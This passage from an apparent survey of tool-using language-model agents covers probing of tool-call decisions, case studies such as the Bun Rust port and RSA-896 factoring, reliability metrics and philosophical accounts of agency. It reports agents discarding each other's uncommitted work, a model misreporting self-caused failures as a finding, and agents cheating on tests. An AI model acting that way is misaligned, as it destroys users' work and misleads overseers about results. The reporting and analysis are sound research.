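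On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B made unnecessary calls on 38.2% of questions and missed necessary ones on 3.5%, whereas Llama-3.2-3B made unnecessary calls on 15.0% and missed necessary ones on 39.0%. The strict definition probably inflates the number of missed calls, because answering directly can be reasonable when a model is right nine times out of ten.

Cheng and colleagues scored their probes by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is more informative than accuracy when one label is much more common than the other:

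```
MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP = needed, and predicted as needed
TN = not needed, and predicted as not needed
FP = not needed, but predicted as needed
FN = needed, but predicted as not needed
```

An MCC of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The same formula can measure how well a model's calls match its need for the tool. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B made 438 necessary calls and 1,526 unnecessary ones, missed 140, and correctly made no call 1,896 times, which gives an MCC of 0.22. Probes for need on arithmetic scored above 0.4 in many of the middle and late layers of most of the models. On factual questions, probes reached that level in far fewer places. Cheng and colleagues suggest that difficulty is visible in a hard sum but may not be in a question about an obscure fact. This fits the concern that the probes partly detect surface features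 of the question.

The team also trained probes to predict whether the model would call a tool. These worked well almost everywhere, and steering along the direction they found corrected most of the wrong decisions. But the direction for needing a tool and the direction for calling one were nearly at right angles at the point where the model produces its next token, so moving along one hardly changes the other. The same was true of a 70-billion-parameter model.

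Cheng and colleagues traced individual questions and found that in most mismatches, the probe for need was right and the call was wrong. They call this a "knowing-doing gap", but the result follows almost automatically from the probe's accuracy. When they made Qwen3-8B's calls follow the probe on new arithmetic questions, mismatches fell from 41.6% to 9.4%, and the remaining mismatches were the probe's errors. A probe that is wrong on 9.4% of questions must be right in at least three quarters of the original mismatches, whether or not the model uses the information.

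The right angle between the probe directions for need and calling is also hard to interpret. Need and calling were only weakly related in the models' behaviour, so the probes would probably point in different directions anyway. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence about need is only correlational. A more direct test would push the hidden state along the direction for need and check whether calls increased.

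Asking the models whether a tool was necessary gave less accurate answers than probing their internal activity. The models' answers had a Matthews correlation coefficient of between 0.07 and 0.23 on arithmetic, and Llama-3.1-8B said that no factual question required a tool. Asking also affected what the models did next, and changed Qwen3-8B's decision about whether to call a tool on 49% of arithmetic questions.

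Most of these tests use single questions, where the need for a tool is relatively easy to define. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained probes on recorded multi-step agent runs from two open models. The probes predicted whether the next step required a tool with 75.3% accuracy for GPT-OSS 20B and 71.4% for Gemma 3 27B, where guessing would give about 50%. Their method lowers accuracy somewhat because it first converts hidden states into more readable features, which loses some information. For GPT-OSS 20B, four of the five most useful features concerned numbers or measurements, another sign that such probes may rely on the content of the request. Removing features changed the probe's predictions, but Tatsat and Shater note that this does not show what causes the model's own tool calls.

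### A compact decision or a reflex

The steering experiments suggest that these models have a compact internal state that starts a tool call. A vector derived from coding tasks also controlled calls to search the web and send email, and it had some effect in long conversations with dozens of tools. If each tool or phrase had its own trigger, a single vector should not work so widely.

The prompt experiments suggest that Qwen3-8B starts tool calls by reflex. An instruction about format was enough to make it begin calls when there was no tool to call, and a single verb in the prompt could stop it from doing so.

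The two readings are compatible, because the first is about how the model carries out the decision and the second is about what triggers it. The same internal state could start a call for a good reason or a bad one. The evidence for such a state is strong in the models tested, and so is the evidence that format and wording affect it. A pure reflex can't explain why requests to review code led to calls with one tool and not another, but the model could produce that result by matching the request to the tool, without assessing whether it needed the tool.

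There is much weaker evidence that the model's need for a tool also affects this state, which is the important question for competence. Probes can predict whether a model needs a tool, but no one has shown that the model uses the same information when it decides whether to call one. Gong and colleagues varied the wording of requests but not whether the model could do the task without help. An experiment could test this by changing only whether the model knows the answer, keeping the prompt's format and the form of the question fixed, and measuring movement along the tool-call vector.

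All these results come from open models, because researchers need access to hidden states, and most of the models are small. Those that Gong and Wu studied had at most 27 billion parameters, and the largest in any of the studies had 70 billion. Gong and colleagues turned off Qwen3-8B's reasoning so that the decision would fall on the first token. A model that reasons at length first can write out whether it needs a tool, and its decision may depend more on that text than on the hidden state at the end of the prompt.

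## What agents achieve and get wrong in real work

The studies of hidden states mostly examined single decisions on short prompts. Deployed agents make thousands of these decisions in a row, often using the newest models, and people depend on their work. Observing them shows whether they can still combine choosing tools, using results and recovering from errors after several days.

Observations of agents in real work usually lack a control. An engineer who gives an agent a large job rarely has it done again by hand, or by a different agent, for comparison. The finished product also doesn't show how much people helped, since a program that an agent wrote alone may look the same as one that an engineer repeatedly had to fix. That information has to come from the people involved, who may have reasons to understate their help.

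### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a popular set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to move Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Many of Bun's crashes came from memory that the program had freed too early or twice, and Rust's compiler rejects much of the code that causes these errors. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025.

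Sumner designed the process and agents wrote the code. He first discussed the translation with Claude for about three hours, which produced a written guide for translating Zig patterns into Rust. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data should stay in memory, and Sumner read over the results. After a trial on three files, the harness ran about 50 workflows, with up to 64 agents at once. In a typical workflow, one agent wrote code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the code change but not the first agent's reasoning.

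Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the output and, when something went wrong, having Claude change the workflow instead of fixing the code by hand. Some of these interventions were essential. About two minutes into the main run, agents sharing one copy of the code began running commands that set aside or discarded uncommitted work, including each other's, so Sumner had Claude forbid those commands. Later, agents wrote long comments to justify workarounds, and Sumner instructed the reviewers to reject any code that needed such a comment. The agents stopped doing this within a few hours.

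The agents used ordinary programming tools: a file editor, version control, a compiler and a test suite. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an outside analysis of the project's history, reports that agents working in parallel at first read a shared log of the compiler's checks. The test suite was written in TypeScript, so it could run unchanged on the Rust version, and it made over a million checks on each of three operating systems. Within two days of the first full run, failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the code once every test passed on all platforms, with none skipped or deleted.

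Few jobs come with such a detailed definition of success. People had spent years building Bun and its tests, and the 11 days and the $165,000 that the model's use would have cost at list prices exclude that work. The 11 days also end at the merge, before the release and 11 rounds of security review.

The new version works. Claude Code has run on it since June, and Willison confirmed this independently by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside the installed program. Sumner reports that it fixes 128 bugs and that the port introduced 19 known ones, all since repaired. One of the 19 came from a line that looks almost identical in Zig and Rust and checks an assumption while the program runs. Zig always runs the code inside such a check, but Rust removes the check and its contents from the version that users receive. This check also added a file to a list, so the released Rust version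 never added the file, and a feature for updating web pages during development sometimes broke.

Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to port Bun. Such estimates tend to be optimistic. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years because the original program keeps changing. Nobody did the port by hand for comparison, but errors in the estimate are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

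### A 270-digit number

RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given large number. RSA-896 is a challenge number of this kind, with 896 bits (270 decimal digits). The factoring record for such numbers had stood at 829 bits since 2020. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the company's Devin agent on 3 September 2026, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896 with Claude on 19 September.

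The agents adapted existing open-source factoring software to run on graphics processors, and used machines that would otherwise have been idle. This required tools for editing and running code, and access to a lot of hardware. The achievement was more in engineering than in mathematics, and was partly due to the existing software and spare processors.

*RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the number and its two factors and states that Weis factored it "with Claude", but it does not describe how they divided the work, so the human share is unknown. Anyone can verify the result by multiplying the factors on a computer, which takes an instant. A reader can also check the last three digits by hand, since the factors end in 919 and 489, whose product is 449,391, and RSA-896 ends in 391.

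In both projects, the agents could use software to find out whether they had succeeded, by running a test suite or checking a multiplication. Much office work has no equivalent check.

### Below the standard for employees

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has argued for testing AI on tasks that people regularly do in their jobs. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on the organisation's own work, including graphic design and planning research. Models had to gather context and use tools, and graders held their output to the standard for employees. In October 2026 the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. The team counts this as failure because a person would still have to find and fix every mistake.

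GPT-6 Astra made one mistake that was hard to spot from the output alone. It had to run a small experiment on other models, and it set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models' abilities. Every tool had worked, and GPT-6 Astra had used the results, but it had not considered that its own settings might have caused the failures.

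*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 65%, although the two are nearly equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models tended to stick with their first attempt and prefer their own output to better work by people.

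The way Epoch chooses tasks makes complete failure more likely. Before the October report, Epoch had removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If Epoch removes tasks once models master them, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail. The average score is more informative, and so are results from other kinds of work.

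The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance projects such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human judges compare their work with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent's work matched or beat the professional's in 2.5% of projects when the index was released, and that the best agent later reached 15.8%, using Claude Fable 5.

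### One successful query, 254 times

Catovic (2026), in *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times*, reports a failure in the software company Funnel's agent for answering questions about company data. In two runs, the open model GLM-5.2 repeated a single database query, 113 times in one run and 254 times in the other. Every call succeeded, so the failure would not have shown up in an error log. In one of the runs, the tool returned only a 20-row preview, and the model kept repeating the query to try to get the rest.

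The model should have predicted that repeating the query would return the same preview. The harness could have counted repeated calls and stopped the run, and the tool could have labelled its output as the first 20 rows of a longer result. Catovic also found saved instructions that referred to nonexistent database tables. Claude Opus 4.8 overcame most of these problems on the same platform, so they made the task harder but not impossible.

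The record of the run shows what the model did but not what would have happened if, say, it had asked the user for help after the second query. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, supply this missing comparison in a simulation. They saved the state of the simulated environment at 1,036 points where an agent had to choose what to do. From each point they made the agent try every permitted type of action: asking the user, searching, making a change it could undo, or making one it could not. The same model then finished the task without further interference. They scored each type of action by its expected utility:

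```
utility = P(success) − λ × cost − η × P(critical error)

λ, η = how heavily to penalise cost and critical errors
```

A critical error is an irreversible action that the agent was not authorised to take. In an invented example, λ, the weight on cost, is 0.2, and η, the weight on the risk of a critical error, is 1. Acting at once succeeds 80% of the time, at a cost of 0.2 and with a 10% risk of a critical error, so its utility is 0.80 − 0.04 − 0.10 = 0.66. Asking first succeeds 82% of the time, at a cost of 0.5 and with a 1% risk, so its utility is 0.82 − 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.71. Asking is better, but an agent that acts at once will still succeed in four cases out of five, and the records of those cases will contain no sign of a bad decision.

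Liu and colleagues trained a small model on these comparisons to choose the type of action for an agent, which modestly improved the average scores of three agents. The method needs an environment that researchers can copy and restart. Nobody can do that with a company's customers, so records of real work will usually lack such comparisons.

### Succeeding every time

A company that lets an agent change customers' bookings needs it to succeed every time, not just once. The measure for this is pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all *k* attempts at a task. Lin and Xu's measure, pass@k, requires only one success. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then:

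```
pass^k = p^k

for p = 90% and k = 8:
pass@8 = 99.999999%
pass^8 = 43%
```

The better measure depends on whether someone can check the result before it takes effect. A programmer with a good test suite can run an agent eight times and keep a version that passes, so pass@8 is relevant. It is less relevant for an agent that issues refunds, which gets no second attempt with the same customer.

An average score for single attempts does not determine pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task. *Fable 5.2 vs Fable 5.1* (Sobel, 2026) reports that the single-attempt success rate rose from 53% to 71% between the two versions when the data company Snorkel AI tested them on 26 programming tasks. The table shows the lowest and highest pass^8 compatible with each average, assuming independent attempts.

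| Average success on one attempt | pass^8 if every task is equally hard | pass^8 if the agent always succeeds on some tasks and never on others |
|---|---|---|
| 53% (Fable 5.1) | 0.6% | 53% |
| 71% (Fable 5.2) | 6% | 71% |

An agent in the last column would be easy to work with because its user would learn which tasks to give it, whereas one in the middle column would have unpredictable failures on every task. Telling them apart takes several attempts at each task. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts, the standard estimate of pass^k is the share of possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only successes. With six successes in eight attempts, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is about 54%.

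Researchers can reset simulated workplaces, which lets agents make repeated attempts. In τ²-bench, for example, an agent and a simulated user must coordinate their actions in a shared environment. A newer benchmark, ORGWorld, simulates nine-hour workdays in which agents deal with changing responsibilities and follow an organisation's rules. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20%.

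The wide spread may come from fairly small differences in hourly reliability. If every hour carried the same independent risk of failure, Fable 5.2 would have a 96% chance of getting through each hour, and a model that completed 20% of days would have an 84% chance. Fable 5.2 would then complete five days in a row about 16% of the time. Real failures are probably not independent. For example, a tool that returns a 20-row preview will cause trouble on every attempt that needs more than 20 rows, and repairing the tool could fix all of those attempts.

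### Model or harness

Such repairs improve the system without improving the model. In *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?*, Lynch (2026) argues that models are "doing the heavy lifting" and that harnesses, which Lynch calls agents, are holding them back. In one example, the coding harness OpenCode divided a new feature into ten subtasks and did them one at a time, although many could have run in parallel. Claude Code sometimes waited several minutes for tests to finish before drafting a description of the change. Harnesses also used expensive models for simple searches that cheaper ones could have done.

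These complaints are plausible, but it isn't clear that they are all about harnesses. If a harness allows several calls at once and the model writes only one, the limitation is in the model. To reduce costs, Lynch proposes having a language model assess how hard each subtask is and pick the cheapest suitable model. That would require the harness to offer this option and the model to use it well. The Bun port also shows that a harness can run dozens of agents in parallel when an expert designs the workflow. Sumner credits Claude Code's workflow feature and would otherwise have had to write a custom harness.

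Product announcements rarely show whether the model or the harness caused an improvement, because developers tend to change both together. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra and an updated harness complete web tasks 1.9 times as fast as the previous combination, but does not say how much each contributed. The Center for AI Safety also tested newer models with a stronger harness, so the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% has at least two causes. Among those newer models, Fable 5 scored 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. If all three used the same harness, the choice of model made a large difference.

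In a cleaner comparison, Catovic's company kept the platform fixed and randomly assigned each new task to GLM-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.8. GLM averaged 19 tool calls per task and Opus 11. GLM took 7.8 seconds per model call, against 18.1 for Opus, but finished its tasks 14% more slowly. If each tool call required one pass through the model, GLM would have spent about 148 seconds per task generating text and Opus about 199, so GLM's extra time presumably went on running tools. The published comparison doesn't report the share of correct answers.

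Gurram did the reverse and kept the model fixed, and Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls far more often with its built-in format than with Gurram's harness. Both parts clearly matter, but a full comparison would have to test each model in each harness. Suppose it produced these invented success rates:

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 48% |
| New model | 50% | 70% |

Changing only the model adds 10 points and changing only the harness adds 8, but changing both adds 30. The remaining 12 points come from using the new model and the new harness together, perhaps because the older model can't use the harness's new features. Those points can't be correctly divided between the two. If real systems behave like this, Lynch could be right that better harnesses would help a great deal, but it would still be wrong to attribute most of the performance to today's models.

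### How closely people supervise

Anthropic concluded from its usage data that people are the third part of the system. Their contribution varies at least as much as those of the other two. Sumner's account is an extreme case because one expert watched the agents for most of 11 days. It can't show what the same agents would have done for a less attentive or less experienced engineer.

People who can intervene in an agent's work may not supervise it carefully. Lynch used to read an agent's plan before letting it start, but often stopped because the plans were painful to read. One plan from GPT-6 Astra listed scattered design details without an overall structure. A record of that session would have shown the plan as approved by a person.

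Agents can also ask for too much help. Lynch started a long task before going to bed, and two minutes later the agent stopped to ask what to name a branch (a separate line of work in version control) and waited all night for the answer. Counting human interventions would make this agent look closely supervised, although nobody was there. Useful figures on supervision would have to distinguish decisions that changed the outcome, such as Sumner's ban on the destructive commands, from approvals given without reading and questions that needed no answer.

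### What long tasks do to the charge of mimicry

The Bun port is strong evidence that these agents used the results of their tools. It succeeded because compilers, tests and reviewers exposed errors and the agents then corrected most of them. The port took 6,778 commits, or recorded sets of changes, and even if each had a 99.9% chance of being faultless, the chance that all of them were would be about 0.1%. The agents reduced the number of failing test files from 972 to 23, which they would not have done by imitating a typical debugging session and ignoring the contents of the error messages.

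The agents must have been proposing repairs that were often close to right. The tests helped by rejecting bad code until something acceptable came along, but that only works if some of the proposals are good. A program of this size can be changed in far too many ways for aimless attempts to pass a million checks in 11 days.

Another objection is that the work was familiar. Models train on a lot of code, Claude has trained with tools like those in Claude Code, and the Zig original gave the agents a pattern for every line. Several of the bugs look like mimicry, since the agents preserved the code's appearance but not its behaviour. People who port programs make this mistake too, and the 19 known cases work out to one per 28,000 lines of the original. But nobody has repeated the port with renamed tools or an invented programming language, so its success doesn't show how much the agents depended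 on familiarity.

The charge is stronger when nothing outside the agent checks the result. GPT-6 Astra's experiment had a method and data, but its headline finding was a product of its own token limit. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes after early use of Fable 5.2 that the remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe. They are also harder for a supervisor to notice. A test suite would not have caught Astra's mistake unless someone had thought to test for it.

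## Whether a tool-using model counts as an agent

Sumner and the team at Epoch AI both call their systems agents, but their results don't depend on the name. Philosophers generally use the word more strictly, for something that acts rather than merely has effects. AI researchers often apply it to programs without implying that the programs have experiences or bear moral responsibility, as Facal (2026) notes in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a conference about the two uses.

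Applying the main accounts of agency to one system makes them easier to compare. Suppose a model runs in a loop with a search tool and a file editor, and a user asks it to update a list of museum opening hours. The model searches for each museum, corrects the wrong entries, rereads the file and stops.

### Autonomy, reactivity and initiative

Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, distinguished a weak and a strong sense of "agent". In the weak sense, an agent is a computer system with four properties. It works without direct human intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state (autonomy). It communicates with other agents or people (social ability), responds promptly to changes in its environment (reactivity), and takes the initiative in pursuing goals (pro-activeness).

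The museum system has all four to some extent. It communicates in ordinary language and chooses its own searches, although it has less autonomy if the harness asks a person to approve every edit. Its reactivity is limited because, if someone else changes the file during a search, the model gets no sign of the change until it reopens the file. It shows initiative only within the task. It may check a museum's holiday closures without being asked, but it starts work only when a person or a timer runs the harness.

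Software of this kind is older than language models. Wooldridge and Jennings quote a 1994 description of a "softbot", a program that issues commands, such as the Unix command for moving a file, and interprets the results. They also count a user as part of the environment, so even a chatbot can be reactive. On their account, tools extend a system's existing agency by widening the range of things it can respond to and change.

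Other definitions are at least as permissive. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders require interaction with the environment, independence from direct control, and learning from past interactions, but *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) points out that their criteria leave out goals. According to *Beyond Personhood* (2024), Christian List and Philip Pettit, who write about the agency of groups, give a simple robot as a standard example of an agent. Wong (2025) complains that much of the literature assumes that artificial systems can act and doesn't ask whether or how that is possible.

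### The intentional stance

In Wooldridge and Jennings' strong sense of "agent", researchers also describe or design the system in terms of beliefs, intentions and other mental states. They defend this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of an intentional system, which is anything whose behaviour people can predict by attributing beliefs, desires and rationality to it. Predicting behaviour this way is called taking the intentional stance.

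Wooldridge and Jennings reserve the word "agent" for systems whose simplest consistent description requires the intentional stance. The stance alone would be too broad a test, since one can describe even a light switch as a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes someone wants it to. They consider that description consistent but useless, because people already have a simpler account of how a switch works.

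The museum system often meets this condition. We can predict its next search from one sentence, "It wants the current hours and believes the museum's own website has them", whereas a prediction from the model's parameters would take billions of calculations. But a mechanical description sometimes predicts behaviour better. Qwen3-8B began a tool call on almost every request when its prompt gave a format for calls but described no tools. The format instruction predicts this, and no sensible set of beliefs and desires does. GLM-5.2 repeated a successful query 254 times, which is also hard to explain as the conduct of a rational being that wanted the missing rows. So a system can be worth treating as an agent on some tasks and not on others.

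Tools make the stance easier to check because they let a model produce actions as well as text. An observer can compare what a model writes about its beliefs with what it does to a file. The small thermostat model, which denied having any tools just after using them, would do badly in this comparison.

*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) recommends the intentional stance because nobody knows how to establish whether AI systems have mental states. It suggests ascribing agency more readily to systems that adapt well in many environments while pursuing coherent goals.

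### A test of adaptation

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy, meaning their rule for choosing actions, if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would not adjust to a wider pipe.

Their main example is a mouse on ice that can go left or right in search of cheese. It may slip and end up on the opposite side:

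```
chance of cheese after choosing right = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)
chance of cheese after choosing left  = p × (1 − q) + (1 − p) × q

p = chance that the mouse ends up on the side it chose
q = chance that the cheese is on the right
```

With *p* = 0.75 and *q* = 0.9, the mouse finds the cheese 70% of the time by going right and 30% by going left. If someone moves the cheese so that *q* is 0.1, the two figures swap. They also swap if the cheese stays put but the ice becomes so slippery that *p* falls to 0.25, in which case the mouse should choose left in order to slide right. The mouse would be an agent if it learned of either change and switched sides, but not if it always went right, even if right had so far been the best choice.

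A thermostat fails this test because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if the heater began to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The trained policy no longer adapts, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

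A language model's parameters are also frozen while it works, but this need not rule it out as an agent, because its behaviour also depends on its context, which can include information about changes from a tool's description or results. Suppose the file editor's new description lists "save" as discarding edits and "export" as keeping them. A model that switches to "export" has adapted without retraining.

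Experiments show that models are unevenly sensitive to the consequences of their actions. A small Qwen model that Lv and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning avoided tools when their descriptions were changed so that they no longer suited the job, but it often failed to find the replacements. DeepEyes scored the same when its zoom tool returned random crops, which suggests that it was not sensitive to what that tool did. Vaid's programming agents cheated much more often when the developer had told them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. This looks like sensitivity to consequences, but the developer's statement may instead have acted as permission to cheat.

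The test counts only changes that a system could know about. When Gurram secretly replaced one argument in a call, a model that carried on as before did not necessarily fail the test. Within that limit, tools help researchers greatly, because changing what a tool does is far easier than changing the world.

### Bodies and self-maintenance

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue in *Transforming Agency* that adaptation of this kind is not enough for agency. They use a 2009 definition with three conditions. An agent must produce or sustain itself, and so distinguish itself from its surroundings (individuality). Its need to keep going must make some things good or bad for it (normativity). It must also be the source of its interactions with its environment and regulate them by those norms (interactional asymmetry).

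A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism continually rebuilds it, sugar is good for it because it would otherwise fall apart, and it changes direction by itself. Barandiaran and Almendros add that habits and a sense of identity can play the part in people that metabolism plays in bacteria. For example, a philosopher works hard to get a sentence right partly because they want to remain a philosopher.

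The museum system fails on individuality because engineers keep its servers running, and on normativity because wrong opening hours are bad for visitors but not for the system. Adding a search tool and a file editor changes neither fact. Tools do help with the remaining condition. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that a model whose output returns to it as input has more influence over what happens next, particularly inside an agent loop. They also leave open whether some future digital system could meet all three conditions.

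Some of their supporting evidence applies better to a bare chatbot than to current agents. They write that a language model has no internal state, which is true of the network between passes, but an agent's transcript and files preserve a great deal of information from one pass to the next. They also write that models never notice their mistakes unless someone prompts them to. In the Bun port, agents corrected thousands of errors that compilers and tests had exposed, although one could call a compiler's message a prompt. These corrections don't undermine their core argument, which concerns what the system is rather than how well it performs. For the same reason, the argument gives an operator little help in predicting whether the system will overwrite the wrong file.

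### The missing individual

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, argue that language-model agents struggle to meet any definition of agency. Before crediting something with plans, an observer must be able to tell it apart from its surroundings (identifiability), follow it through a session (continuity), recognise it in later sessions (persistence) and describe it without contradiction (consistency). Language models make this difficult because they store nothing between passes, can answer the same prompt differently, can act differently after a small change in wording, and receive information about the world only as tokens.

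Perrier and Bennett grant that tools help, because calls follow a schema and leave a log that an observer can inspect. But tools can also blur an agent's boundaries. If the harness runs the museum task from both ends of the list at once, with one model, one set of instructions and one shared file, it isn't obvious whether this is one agent or two.

Companies raise the same difficulty, since they have no bodies and their staff and plans change. Perrier and Bennett answer that stable legal practices hold a company together. A developer could imitate this to some extent by giving an agent an account, a permanent log and a file of commitments. Perrier and Bennett would object that the model might still contradict the file. This is a fair objection, but it concerns reliability, which varies between models.

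A developer can also remove the randomness by making the sampler always pick the most likely token. The remaining feature, sensitivity to wording, depends partly on training. Renaming tools lowered accuracy far more in Lv and colleagues' imitation-trained model than in the copy trained by reinforcement learning.

The Bun port suggests that a goal can persist even if no individual agent does. The project stayed on course because the translation guide, the code and the tests outlasted each agent, and because Sumner was watching. Perrier and Bennett say the effect of these identity problems is largely an empirical question, and want developers to measure it before and during deployment.

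### Borrowed goals

Arora claims that agency is an illusion because models predict tokens. Another argument is that the system seems to pursue no goals of its own, since the user chose the museum task and a programmer wrote the loop. According to *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), philosophers hold that an artificial system lacks agency until it can deliberate about and evaluate goals it has set for itself.

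But an employee who updates the same list is an agent, even though a manager set the task and the working hours, so the origin of the goal can't be decisive. The argument works only if the employee can do something the model can't, such as weigh the task against other aims and refuse it. Models do refuse some requests, but developers trained them to, and it is hard to say whether a trained refusal involves any weighing. People's values also come partly from an upbringing they didn't choose. Tools let a system pursue a goal for longer and set intermediate goals, but they don't change where the original goal came from.

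Floridi accepts that the system acts but denies that it is intelligent. The Moritz College of Law's lecture notice *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent* summarises his view that AI systems solve problems and shape outcomes "without any understanding, intention, or genuine reasoning". In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (2023), van Lier rejects the claim that these systems have no intelligence, but doubts that they are agents. Van Lier defines an agent more narrowly, as something that things can be "up to". In contrast to Floridi, Barandiaran and Almendros call language models collective intelligence without agency, because the models draw on what millions of people have written.

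They could all expect the same edits to the museum list, but part of their disagreement is factual because it concerns whether models reason. Khan and colleagues saw o4-mini simulate a plan, find that it failed and replace it with one that worked. Anyone who denies that this was genuine reasoning has to explain what more genuine reasoning would require.

### Agency by degrees

Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, replaces the yes-or-no question with a profile of five dimensions. For the museum task, the profile might look like this:

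| Dimension | The model without tools | The model with search and a file editor |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Keeps to the request within a reply | Keeps to the request over many steps |
| Autonomy | Waits for a person after each reply | Chooses each step, unless a person must approve it |
| Direct effect on the world | None, except through a reader | Changes the file |
| Long-term planning | Can write a plan | Can also carry out, check and revise the plan |
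| Acting for reasons | Disputed | Disputed, but open to tests that change the tool's results |

On such an account, tools make a large difference to a model's direct effects, but their influence on autonomy and planning varies more. Two people can agree on a model's whole profile and still disagree about how much of it justifies calling the model an "agent".

Functionalists, who define mental states by the role they play between inputs and outputs, can go further. Barandiaran and Almendros reject functionalism but concede that it makes genuine agency in language models hard to rule out. A person who reads a forecast of rain and takes an umbrella draws an inference from a description of the world, and a model can draw the same inference. But functionalism requires internal states that play the right role. Gong and colleagues found an internal state that starts tool calls, but nobody has shown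 that a model's need for a tool controls that state.

### The Chinese room

John Searle gave a famous philosophical version of the charge of mimicry in his 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a book of rules in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man identifies the characters by their shapes and follows the rules to write answers as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding, because a computer running the same program has nothing that the man lacks.

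No test of performance can answer this charge, because Searle assumes that the room's answers are perfect. Some critics replied that the man is only one part of the room and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responded that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors, and that he would then contain the whole system but still not understand Chinese.

Another reply, more relevant to tools, is that if the program controlled a robot with a camera and arms, its symbols would have causal links to the things they stand for. Searle answered that the man in the room would receive the camera's signals as more symbols, and that his replies would move the arms without his knowing it. A tool-using model receives search results as tokens and makes edits by outputting tokens, much as the man does with symbols, so by Searle's argument the tools would not give it understanding.

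Tools do matter if the meaning of a symbol depends partly on what causes its use. When a museum starts closing an hour earlier, its website changes, then the search result, and then the entry the model writes in the file. A model without tools would keep giving the hours from its training data. The quality of this contact with the world depends on the tool, however, and a dummy thermometer provides none.

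Barandiaran and Almendros question whether people can trust their intuitions about Searle's Chinese room. They estimate that GPT-3 needs about 350 trillion operations to read an essay of 1,750 tokens and write a 250-token summary. A person doing one operation every ten seconds, 40 hours a week, would need about 500 million years to finish. Intuitions about one man with a rule book may not apply to a process of that size. This weakens Searle's argument, but it gives no reason to think the process involves understanding.

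Searle's argument is also about understanding, not agency. Floridi could accept all of it and still call the museum system an agent. The argument counts against agency only when combined with the premise that nothing can act without understanding what it is doing.

### Block's machine

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. The machine could pass for a person in a test of that length, but Block considered it no more intelligent than a toaster. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it.

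The machine would also pass tests that rename a tool or alter its result, because its table could include an entry for every change. Such tests are informative about real models only because real models are too small to hold the table. If just ten tokens are sensible at each step, there are 10^20 sensible sequences of 20 tokens, more than 500 million for each of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. A model can memorise many familiar exchanges, but it has to produce most of its responses in some other way.

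The learner in Malach and colleagues' proof is a small lookup table, yet with an external tape as a tool it can add numbers of any length. So looking things up can't be the only thing that makes Block's machine unintelligent. Block's machine stores finished answers, whereas the small table stores steps that also work for sums nobody has written down.

### Notebooks, calculators and the extended mind

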